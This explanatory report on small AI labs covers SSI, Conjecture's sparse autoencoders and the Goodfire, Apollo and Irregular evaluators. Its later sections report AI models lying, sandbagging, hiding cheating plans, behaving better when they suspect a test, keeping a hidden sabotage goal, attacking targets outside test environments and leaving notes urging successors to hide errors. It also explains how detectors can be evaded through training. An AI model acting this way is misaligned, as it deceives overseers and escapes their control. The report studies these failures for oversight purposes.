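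The argument is stronger for discovering an idea than for building a leading system. Sutskever accepts this distinction. He told Patel that much more computing power helps in building the very best system, especially when everyone uses the same methods. In July 2026 he said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and that a large Nvidia computer would let it do so. SSI had enough computing power to persuade Nvidia, but apparently not enough to scale up its research.

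Nvidia's money alone would not pay for ten times the computing power. Over five years, it would raise SSI's annual budget from $600 million to $1.6 billion, less than a threefold increase. The rest of the tenfold increase would have to come from more efficient chips, good terms from Nvidia, a low starting point or further investment.

The scale problem is more serious for alignment because some failures may appear only in large models. A lab that plans to find the method first and scale it up later could run into its hardest safety problems after it has spent most of its money and its investors want results.

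### An approach described only in outline

Sutskever's research starts from generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. He thinks today's models do this far worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He would expect a student who practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well to have the better career. He thinks people can learn from so little experience because they have a better method of learning, and he says he has ideas about what it is. He wouldn't describe them to Patel, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely.

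He thinks the same weakness may explain why alignment is difficult. A model has to learn human values from limited examples and then act on them in situations its developers did not foresee. If it generalised more reliably, it might do both better. This idea has some support from emergent misalignment, where training a model to write insecure code could also make it lie about unrelated subjects.

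But better generalisation could also make some failures worse. A model that learned to cheat from a flawed scoring system might cheat more skilfully and in more situations. It is unclear whether it would instead understand what its developers had meant, and Sutskever says nobody can yet answer questions of this kind.

He is more specific about the aim, which is to build an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning any being that can feel. He suspects this would be easier than making it care only about people, because he expects the AI itself to be sentient. He argues that people feel some empathy for animals because the brain uses the same circuits to understand others as to understand itself. Both the prediction of sentience and the analogy with the brain are speculative.

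Patel pointed out that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them. An AI that cared equally about all sentient life might then give human interests very little weight. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He also wanted to limit the power of the strongest systems but did not know how. A year later, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on future systems.

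When Patel asked what distinguished SSI's way of making superintelligence safe, Sutskever named its technical approach. He expects companies to adopt similar alignment strategies as AI becomes more powerful. The case for founding SSI therefore depends heavily on a technical idea that outsiders have not seen. If that idea is wrong, SSI has no other distinct safety strategy, at least in Sutskever's public account.

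### From a straight shot to gradual release

SSI called itself the first "straight-shot" superintelligence lab because it would go directly to its final goal. When asked in November 2025 whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe". He saw value in staying out of the market, where companies face difficult trade-offs, but said SSI might change course because the research could take a long time and the world would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work.

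Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He said that even people who work on AI struggle to imagine much more capable systems, and that demonstrating one is far more persuasive than writing an essay about it. He expected that seeing stronger systems would make companies more cautious and push governments to act. His argument resembles part of Anthropic's case for working at the frontier, although SSI had presented itself as an alternative to competing there.

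Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why AI would be different. Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually even under the original plan. He compares it to a very able 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and who would become a programmer or a doctor through experience after release rather than knowing every job from the start.

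A system like that would be hard to test because, if it keeps learning, the model an evaluator approves in January may behave differently in June. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant quoted by Globes, warns that constant learning could change a model's nature in unexpected ways. SSI would need to monitor the system throughout its use and be able to undo what it had learned. It would also need to watch for failures across many copies, since Patel suggested that copies doing different jobs might combine what they had learned.

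Gradual release is probably safer than releasing a superintelligence all at once, but it would also bring back much of the commercial pressure SSI was founded to avoid. Once people use a model at work, they will complain about delays, ask for features and compare it with Claude or ChatGPT, and investors will have sales figures to look at. SSI could limit this pressure by releasing only demonstrations or admitting a small number of testers, though either choice would bring in less money for research.

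### The model expected in August 2026

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology publication, reports his remark and a hint from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI. Casado wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, but he did not name the model or its developer.

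On 26 August Globes reported that Baker expected the launch by early the following week. It listed Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia among SSI's investors and reported an estimate that some of the company's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI did not confirm a date. Stories about what the model could do relied on unnamed people or on posts that did not identify SSI, so they are poor evidence that such a model exists, let alone that it is safe.

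SSI does not seem to have made a public release by the end of November. Singh's late-October survey of neolabs mentions a product from Thinking Machines Lab but none from SSI.

The missed date could mean that Baker was wrong about the plan, that the model disappointed its developers, or that SSI found a safety problem and waited. Waiting for safety reasons would be strong evidence that SSI can resist its investors, but only if it disclosed the problem. As things stand, outsiders can't tell a careful delay from an ordinary technical failure.

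### What secrecy protects and what it hides

After two years, SSI had published no research results, according to 机器之心, and SiliconANGLE also found no notable models or papers. SSI fails the standard of outside checking because it has no known safety experiment for other researchers to repeat, and the Future of Life Institute's comparison of nine developers does not include it.

Nvidia is the main outsider known to have seen SSI's closely guarded research. Its announcement says that it invested after getting "rare access". Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* infers that Nvidia would not have spent so much unless it was reasonably certain that the work would produce results. The investment is some evidence of technical promise, because Nvidia has expert staff and was risking its own money.

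Nvidia's investment in SSI is much weaker evidence of alignment. Nvidia sells chips to SSI and gains if the company trains larger models. It has also invested in Anthropic and Thinking Machines, so it can profit from the industry's growth without being right about any one company. In its announcement, Nvidia calls SSI's goal "robustly aligned" AI but does not describe a safety test or its result.

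Secrecy has advantages. Sutskever told Patel that when a company reveals a new kind of system, rivals may not know how it works, but they learn that it is possible and will look for the method themselves. If SSI has discovered a better way for machines to learn, publishing it could help less careful developers build dangerous systems sooner. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model also suggests that teams take fewer risks when they can't see how close their rivals are.

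SSI has kept only part of this advantage. In its announcement with Nvidia, SSI let every other developer know that it had research it thought worth scaling up, and its investors' remarks encouraged speculation about a breakthrough. Rivals could respond by speeding up their own work without having seen any results.

SSI could disclose much of what outsiders want to know without revealing its training methods. It could say how many of its 50 or so employees work mainly on alignment and how much computing power they have. It could publish the tests a model must pass before release and name the person who can stop a training run. It could also let an evaluator such as METR examine its work in confidence and publish a judgement, as Anthropic did with its risk report. Even a short finding that SSI does the safety work it describes would be more useful than another statement of its aims.

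Because SSI is secretive, outsiders also can't tell how much of its money pays for safety. The company develops safety and capabilities together, and if Sutskever is right about generalisation, one experiment could advance both. But a company working only on capabilities could describe its research in the same words. Outsiders also don't know whether SSI has a frontier model to study. It can afford several years of alignment research, but it may have to do that research on models much weaker than its rivals'.

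### SSI among the neolabs

SSI is unusually well funded even for a neolab. The 29 companies in The Economist's count had raised $23 billion, and if that includes SSI's $8 billion, SSI accounts for more than a third of the total. The other 28 would then have raised an average of about $540 million each, enough for a lot of work on small and open models but very little training at the frontier.

At most ten of the 29 neolabs had released a commercial product, so having nothing to sell is normal. Publishing nothing is less common, since slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. A small lab that releases code lets outsiders test some of its work, even if it has no customers.

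Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, has similar origins but made a different choice. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. NVIDIA also invested in the lab and, as part of a partnership, plans to supply it with at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. Outsiders can use that figure, unlike SSI's promised order of magnitude, to gauge how much computing power the lab expects to have.

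Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning AI models. Selling it exposes the company to the customers and deadlines that SSI wanted to avoid, and does not show that the company's own models are safe. But alignment researchers can use a service like Tinker to train a model on bad examples and see how it changes, as in the work on emergent misalignment, and SSI has not offered them anything comparable.

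## Conjecture: alignment research on a small budget

Daniel Gross, the SSI co-founder who left for Meta, had earlier invested in Conjecture, a much smaller alignment company. It started in London with four people in late 2021 and launched publicly the following spring. In 2022 it raised roughly $10 million, which is about one eight-hundredth of SSI's reported total and would pay for less than two and a half hours of Anthropic's SpaceX contracts. Conjecture never trained a frontier model.

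Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built some of the largest openly available language models at the time. Conjecture (2022) said its investors included Gross, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, who also backed Anthropic.

### Paying for research with products

Conjecture chose to be a company because it thought products would let it raise money quickly and still leave it free to do research. If many investors were interested, it could pick the ones who supported its mission. It had not decided what to sell, but the options included access to useful models, interpretability tools and finished software. The founders believed they could make a profit without advancing the frontier.

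The founders also kept control. Leahy held the only seat on the board and would have three votes if the board grew. As at Anthropic, this protected the mission from investors but not from the founders.

Conjecture's plan depended on making sales before its money ran out. By mid-2023 it had at least 22 employees. If each cost $300,000 a year, salaries alone would use up $10 million in about 18 months. Its first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, came out in early 2023 and competed with several established services. Conjecture also tried to raise more from investors who cared about AI safety, but outside critics reported that this largely failed and that the company went back to ordinary venture capital. It failed the affordability test because it had no dependable income and no prospect of a second large funding round.

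### Secrecy by default

From the start, Conjecture kept its research private unless it decided to publish. Leahy argued that nobody can take information back once it has spread. He also thought that alignment researchers would almost certainly stumble on ways to make AI more capable, because poor alignment limits a model's usefulness. Conjecture therefore reviewed each piece of work before publishing it and did not release its models by default.

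In July 2022 Conjecture published a full policy on infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. Staff worked on separate projects and might not know that others existed, while Leahy had access to all of them. Orthogonal, another alignment group, called the policy a sensible precedent. But employees who see only part of a company's work can't judge whether the whole is making AI safer, so a great deal depends on the chief executive's judgment.

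Even with this policy, Conjecture was more open than SSI. In its first year it regularly posted preliminary results on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and one of those posts became its best-known work.

### Separating overlapping features

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) describes a likely cause, called superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

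*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives the example of a model that writes "prince" because its internal activity is 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young. Researchers see only the total, a list of numbers, and have to work out the parts.

A smaller example shows why this is hard. Suppose that the list has only two numbers but the network uses three features:

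A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Both 2A and 3A + B + C produce (2, 0), so a researcher who observes those numbers can't be certain which one the network is using. If features are usually inactive, 2A is the better guess, because it needs one feature instead of three.

A sparse autoencoder applies this preference automatically. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge presented a simple version in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The autoencoder takes a list x from the network it is studying, calculates how strongly each candidate feature is active, and uses those strengths, c, to rebuild the list:

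c = max(0, Mx + b)

rebuilt x = Dc

Each column of D is one candidate feature. Training adjusts M, b and D to reduce

error in the rebuilt list + α × (sum of the strengths in c)

The second term penalises explanations that use many features. In the example above, the strengths add up to 2 for the first explanation and 5 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the first.

The researchers were not sure that this would find the features a network really used, since other features might rebuild the lists just as well. So they tested it on invented data whose true features they knew. They made twice as many features as there were numbers in each list, with some features more common than others and some tending to appear together. For each true feature, they found the most similar learned one, and they averaged the similarities.

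With a suitable α, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely, even when it had room for up to eight times as many features as existed. When α was too low, it rebuilt the lists accurately from the wrong features, so a good reconstruction is not enough to show that an explanation is correct.

They had less success with a real language model, a six-layer network they had trained on Wikipedia, which used lists of 256 numbers. They didn't know this model's true features, so they compared autoencoders of different sizes, which should agree if they have found the true features. The autoencoders often disagreed. The researchers estimated very tentatively that the model had more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each number in the list. They warned that, at that ratio, applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training them.

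Sharkey later regretted giving that number because many readers took it too seriously. He also suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The penalty also makes an autoencoder understate how active a feature is. One reader gave the example of a feature whose true strength is 2. An autoencoder that minimises (c − 2)² + c would set c to 1.5.

### From a toy network to Claude

Other researchers soon repeated the test on synthetic data. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions one replication by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Because Conjecture's code was proprietary, the replicators wrote and published their own. Conjecture's work was therefore partly open to outside checking, since the report had enough detail for others to rebuild the experiment without the original code.

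Sharkey then supervised the study by Huben and colleagues, which found features in language models that were easier to interpret than single neurons. In October 2023 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and split that activity into up to 131,000 features. It applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet the next year. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* cites Conjecture's report first when it introduces sparse autoencoders.

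It is uncertain how much of this work Conjecture made possible. Sharkey writes that both 2023 studies used the method in the report or a slight modification of it. Anthropic describes the earlier reports as independent investigations prompted by its own paper on superposition. Researchers were already using the underlying mathematics, sparse coding, in the 1990s, before either company existed. Conjecture showed early and publicly that a very simple version could work.

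Sharkey estimates that this saved interpretability researchers between 0.1 and 4 months, a modest claim about his own work. A defender of Conjecture suggested that such work had taken three people about two weeks. At $300,000 a year each, that would be about $35,000 in salaries. But Conjecture's critics pointed out that a fair estimate of the cost has to include the projects that led nowhere, and the company raised $10 million to pay for all of them.

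Even so, the case is encouraging for small teams. They can test an idea on synthetic data for very little money, and a larger lab can pick it up if it works. But this depends on the small team publishing its results, and Anthropic might well have reached Conjecture's result by itself a few months later. Conjecture also did not follow up on its success. By June 2023 all three researchers had left, and the company had moved on to a different plan.

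### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture announced the new plan, Cognitive Emulation, in February 2023. According to a summary reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the plan aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI is an AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work. Conjecture thought that building a system with limits known in advance would be much simpler than giving a very capable one the right goals, and that doing so would be a useful step towards full alignment.

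Such a system would also reason in ways that people could follow. Suppose that an insurer wants to automate its claims. It could give the whole task to one AI agent and look only at the decision. A system in the spirit of Cognitive Emulation might instead extract the facts, compare them with the policy and calculate a payment in separate steps, with a person able to check each result. The part that reads dates would have no way to send money. (The example is only an illustration.)

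Conjecture's *Our Story* compares language models to aircraft engines. It attributes the Wright brothers' success to building a glider they could control before worrying about power. Conjecture wanted to build the aircraft around the engine.

The engine analogy leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the language model inside each step, unlike an engine, might plan. If people can read the steps but not the computation that produces them, the written reasons may not be the real ones, as with the OpenAI model that learned to hide its plans to cheat. Narrower steps would limit the damage, but they might also make the system less useful than a rival's unrestricted agent.

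Conjecture turned parts of the idea into products. It offered to automate work for selected businesses and let them review every step. Conjecture's *Applications* describes a team that turned its research into tools for such customers. By December 2024, Conjecture had Tactics, a tool for building AI applications. That month, its *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* argued that people should treat AI systems as software to develop, test and maintain, rather than as "magic brains that we talk to".

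This is sensible engineering advice, and the products put some of it into practice. But a workflow that a customer can inspect is far from a system with human-level abilities that stays within known limits, which remained a proposal. Outsiders could not assess the plan for building that system because Conjecture withheld much of the technical detail under its infohazard policy. Forum readers who asked for a concrete research path in 2023 got no answer.

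### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the forum of the effective altruism movement, from which the company recruited heavily. They judged most of its research poor. In their view, its posts presented selected evidence too confidently, and all of its public work together would not have met the standard of a single workshop paper. They also thought the company had hired too many people before finding a promising research direction.

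The charges about candour were more serious. The critics wrote that Conjecture told venture capitalists its main interest was products and told safety researchers it was safety. They also accused it of exaggerating its standing in the field to governments. They cited Leahy's claim in 2019, when he was a student, that he had reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2. His model turned out to be weaker than the smallest official version, and he publicly admitted the mistake.

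They judged Conjecture's effect on the AI race mainly by what Leahy had done earlier. They argued that EleutherAI had helped to create Stability AI, which raised $100 million to build advanced models, and they expected Conjecture to start scaling up models too if its products failed. But they considered its effect on the race far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They advised people to work elsewhere and donors to wait until the company had fixed its problems.

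Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It said much of the material was outdated and came from confidential talks with funders in 2022. The critics replied that more than 90 percent of the post rested on public information and their own views, though they removed some details and softened the tone. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already admitted this publicly. It rejected the charge about the race, arguing that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that anyone worried about a race should campaign for a ban.

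Readers were divided over the critique. In *Omega's Shortform*, one told the critics, who posted as Omega, that he strongly disagreed with it but thought the part about character was its most important section. Another argued that a lab looking for rare breakthroughs should expect most of its early projects to fail. The critics answered that $10 million and a staff of twenty were a lot to devote to speculation.

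Later events suggest the critics were too harsh about the research. They mentioned the sparse autoencoder report only in passing, and four months later Anthropic published its own study using the same basic method. Sharkey thinks this partly justifies the policy of publishing quick, rough results. The claims about investors and governments are harder to judge, because the critics could not name their sources and former employees gave at least one reader a different account. In its answer about the race, Conjecture fairly criticized larger companies but did not address what EleutherAI had done.

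### From research to campaigning

Leahy was already campaigning by the time of the critique, and had signed the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. That November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain and argued for a halt to AGI development with ControlAI, a nonprofit that tries to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

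In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was becoming ControlAI's US director. That summer the company's website still described its research and products in the present tense, but the three newest articles it listed were from December 2024. Two of them were guides to building simple games and web applications with Tactics.

Estimates of Conjecture's size are poor. Built In London's *Conjecture*, an undated directory entry, lists 17 employees. CyberDB's *Conjecture* estimates annual revenue at $1 million and total funding at $25 million but gives no source for either figure. If the staff and revenue figures were both right for the same year, and each employee cost $300,000 a year, revenue would have covered about a fifth of the payroll.

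Critics predicted that Conjecture would turn to scaling up models, but it had not done so before it began to wind down. This is weak evidence of restraint, because Conjecture could hardly have afforded to train a leading model. It also never had a profitable product, so it was never tested on whether it would give one up for safety.

Leahy now campaigns full-time against superintelligence, an approach Conjecture's reply recommended in 2023. The campaign needs neither a frontier model nor investors who expect a return, but it leaves Cognitive Emulation without the company that was supposed to build it.

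## Goodfire, Apollo Research and Irregular: companies that work on other developers' models

Conjecture tried to fund alignment research by selling products that had little to do with it. Goodfire, Apollo Research and Irregular sell research and testing, and their customers include the companies that build the most capable models. None of the three trains a frontier model, so what they can learn depends largely on the access developers give them.

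### Goodfire: a business built on interpretability

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation in San Francisco that started in 2024. Menlo Ventures, which also owns shares in Anthropic, led its $50 million funding round in April 2025, and Anthropic also invested, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, puts the total raised at $209 million. That is about 20 times what Conjecture raised in 2022, but would cover only about two days of Anthropic's computing contracts with SpaceX.

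Several of Goodfire's partners want to learn something from their own models, which is a different aim from making them safer. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, used Goodfire's tools to find biological concepts in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports Goodfire's claim that it identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model from the company Prima Mente. Goodfire gets deep access to such models because the partners own them and want to know what is inside. This work makes Goodfire less dependent on frontier labs, but it could also draw its researchers away from alignment.

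Goodfire's most discussed result challenges the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is the assumption behind Conjecture's sparse autoencoders. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for this idea. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". He estimated that roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main function, often with small related ones, and about 7 percent had two.

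That leaves about 3 percent without such a simple description. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that would be 60,000 poles, which could easily include something important. Knowing what each neuron mainly does is only a first step towards explaining how neurons combine to produce a lie. thezvi considers the work valuable but warns that the 90 percent is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent. Some OpenAI staff called it a historic moment, while interpretability specialists were more measured.

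Goodfire didn't need permission for this audit because anyone can download Qwen3-32B. Cammarata says most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. If others confirm this, Goodfire will have changed how researchers study frontier models without having one of its own. Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research when OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

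### Can a check survive being used in training?

Goodfire also uses interpretability to change models, through retraining methods that target particular parts of a model's inner workings. It says one application reduced hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a debate among safety researchers about whether retraining models this way spoils interpretability as an independent check.

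A detector can read a model's internal activity and flag dishonesty. If developers train the model to avoid triggering the detector, the model can either become honest or represent its dishonesty in a form the detector misses. OpenAI ran into the same problem when it penalised a model's written thoughts about cheating.

The result could be misleading. Suppose that before training, a model gives 100 dishonest answers and the detector catches 90. After training, the detector flags only 5. If it still catches 90 percent of dishonest answers, the model now gives about 6. If training has reduced the share it catches to 10 percent, the model gives 50. The detector flags 5 answers in both cases, so the developer needs another way to count dishonest answers.

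The developer has an answer key for hallucinations, because people can compare a model's statements with reliable sources. The objection is much stronger for deception by very capable models, where there may be none. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, defends the wider project by saying that interpretability will let people "ultimately design intelligence rather than stumbling into it". That explains why Goodfire wants to use interpretability in training, but it does not show that the detectors would remain reliable.

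Developers could reduce the risk by using some detectors only for tests and never in training. They could also have an unchanged copy of the model read the new model's answers and run a detector on that copy, so that training could not alter the activity the detector measures. Goodfire plans a platform that would be more selective than training against a detector. According to Venture Capital Access Online, it would let users find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and train only those. This might damage the rest of the model less, but someone would still have to test whether the old detectors worked afterwards.

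### Apollo Research: from charity to company

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who develop and use them. When Apollo launched in 2023, the charity Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, holding its money and providing its legal status. Apollo was about $1.4 million short of its first-year budget and was already considering becoming a for-profit company, according to *Announcing Apollo Research*. By December 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it was still seeking recurring seven-figure donations, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

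Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, because it expected demand for its tests to grow and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It raised an undisclosed sum from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. A separate product team is building software to monitor AI coding agents. Donors still fund its governance work and some of its research, so Apollo does not have to make a profit on everything it does.

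Apollo has also tried to protect its mission from investors. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. If the board grows to six, a second seat will be reserved for a mission director. Mission directors will hold a third of the votes at either size, so they can't block a decision alone. Anthropic's trustees, by comparison, elect a majority of the board.

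### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. The models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, were not yet capable of full-blown schemes, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or doing badly in a test.

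The researchers tried to reduce covert actions with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to think about written rules before it acts. The rules forbade covert actions and required the model to be open about what it was doing. The researchers trained the models on examples first and then with reinforcement learning. They also included examples that discouraged the models from refusing ordinary requests. They evaluated the models in 26 test setups with more than 180 environments, many of them quite unlike the training examples, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

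The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold reduction for both. In some of the remaining failures, a model cited the rules correctly in its reasoning but broke them anyway. In others, it misquoted the rules to justify its actions.

The reduction is hard to interpret because the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the training made them do so more explicitly. The effect of this can be written as

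measured rate = (1 − a) × r + a × t

Here a is the share of tests that the model recognises, r is how often it acts covertly when it thinks the situation is real, and t is how often it does so when it thinks it is in a test. Suppose that r is 10 percent and t is zero. If training raised a from 20 to 96 percent and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall from 8 to 0.4 percent. The model would look twenty times better in tests and behave exactly as before outside them. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

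The researchers edited the models' reasoning to check whether recognising a test changed how the models behaved. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them less common. Awareness of the test therefore explains some of the good behaviour, but it's unclear how the trained models would act when they had no reason to suspect a test.

Two further experiments suggest that this kind of training is fragile. In one, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a fictional "GPT-5". Anti-scheming training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In the other, they trained a safer model further on performance alone, and it acted covertly more often. A developer could therefore undo the effects of this training by continuing to train a model after evaluators have approved it.

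A customer could have tested the finished models, but only OpenAI could put o3 through the new training and inspect its full reasoning. The study is good evidence that a small company can do important work at the frontier when a developer cooperates. The partners also published results that made OpenAI's method look less reliable, which an ordinary contractor might have found difficult.

But reading a model's reasoning may become less useful. The models in the study sometimes reasoned in odd terms that people could not follow. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI has since changed its models' design so they can think more before each written step, which may hide more of their reasoning. In September 2026, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

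### Irregular: tests of hacking and security

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, started in 2023 and has raised $80 million. CTech reports that the investment firm Sequoia put in $30 million and, a few weeks later, joined Redpoint and others in a round of about $50 million. Brandom (2025), in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*, cites an unnamed source for a valuation of $450 million. The company had millions of dollars in annual revenue by then. Its customers have a more immediate reason to pay than Apollo's, because a model that attackers can steal or misuse is a problem today.

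Irregular runs controlled simulations to test how well a model can hack and withstand attacks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), which advised on the investment, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that use Irregular's service. Irregular's tests include getting past antivirus software and carrying out an attack without human help. OpenAI cited Irregular's work in the security evaluations of o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic cited it in those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* adds that the company works with the British government and co-wrote a paper with RAND, a research institute, on protecting model weights from theft.

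Irregular can get access to unreleased models. In a survey response in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final candidates for release. It listed METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) among the independent labs it worked with. Such access is enough to measure what a model can do, but it need not include the training run or the model's internal activity.

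Most of this is security work, so it protects people from misuse more than from misaligned models. In 2026, though, hacking tests also exposed alignment failures when some models attacked real targets outside the exercise. Anthropic's models did this in tests that an outside partner had built. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models acted outside the intended boundaries. It blamed a combination of the test configurations, the controls on them and the models' growing abilities.

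Some of these tests involve switching off safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The more realistic the test, the more damage the model can do if it gets out of the test environment. A company that runs such tests therefore needs to be as good at containment as the developer, at least while it has the model. This is expensive for a small company, and the developer still keeps some of the responsibility because it decides which model to supply and which safeguards to remove.

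### What access OpenAI gave its assessors

Apollo had a clear idea of what it needed. On 29 September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it joined the OpenAI pilot on narrower terms. The arrangements differ for each assessor, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

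| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI agrees the models and periods they study |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
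| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |

Apollo will be able to see code, training data, unfinished models and records of reinforcement learning, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. These records are useful because a test of the finished model might never show how a harmful behavior began. For example, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

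But OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it is technically infeasible. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that any follow-up about confidential information has to go through OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

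Apollo did win some protection. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how missing evidence limits its conclusions. Readers can at least see where the report has gaps, even if they can't judge how important the missing material was.

thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms that the assessors themselves published support much of its criticism.

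More access would help assessors only if they had time to use it. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing key details. Many evaluators may face the same problem, because a frontier lab can produce records far faster than a small outside team can read them.

### When the client pays

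An evaluator that offends a developer can lose both its access and its income. OpenAI pays some outside assessors or subsidises their computing power, but payment never depends on a favourable result, according to the marketing blog Stan Ventures. That rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will hire the same evaluator again.

An evaluator can better afford to be honest if it has several clients, or other income such as Apollo's donations. If a hypothetical evaluator has four clients, each paying $5 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing one of them by 20 percentage points, its expected loss is $1 million a year. With a single client paying $20 million a year, the same risk would mean an expected loss of $4 million a year.

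Goodfire has a slightly different role at OpenAI, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement could be very good for alignment, since Goodfire will see training as it happens and OpenAI can act on what Goodfire finds. But outsiders should treat Goodfire's work as help with the research and rely on the other three for an independent check.

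### When a developer wants to buy the company

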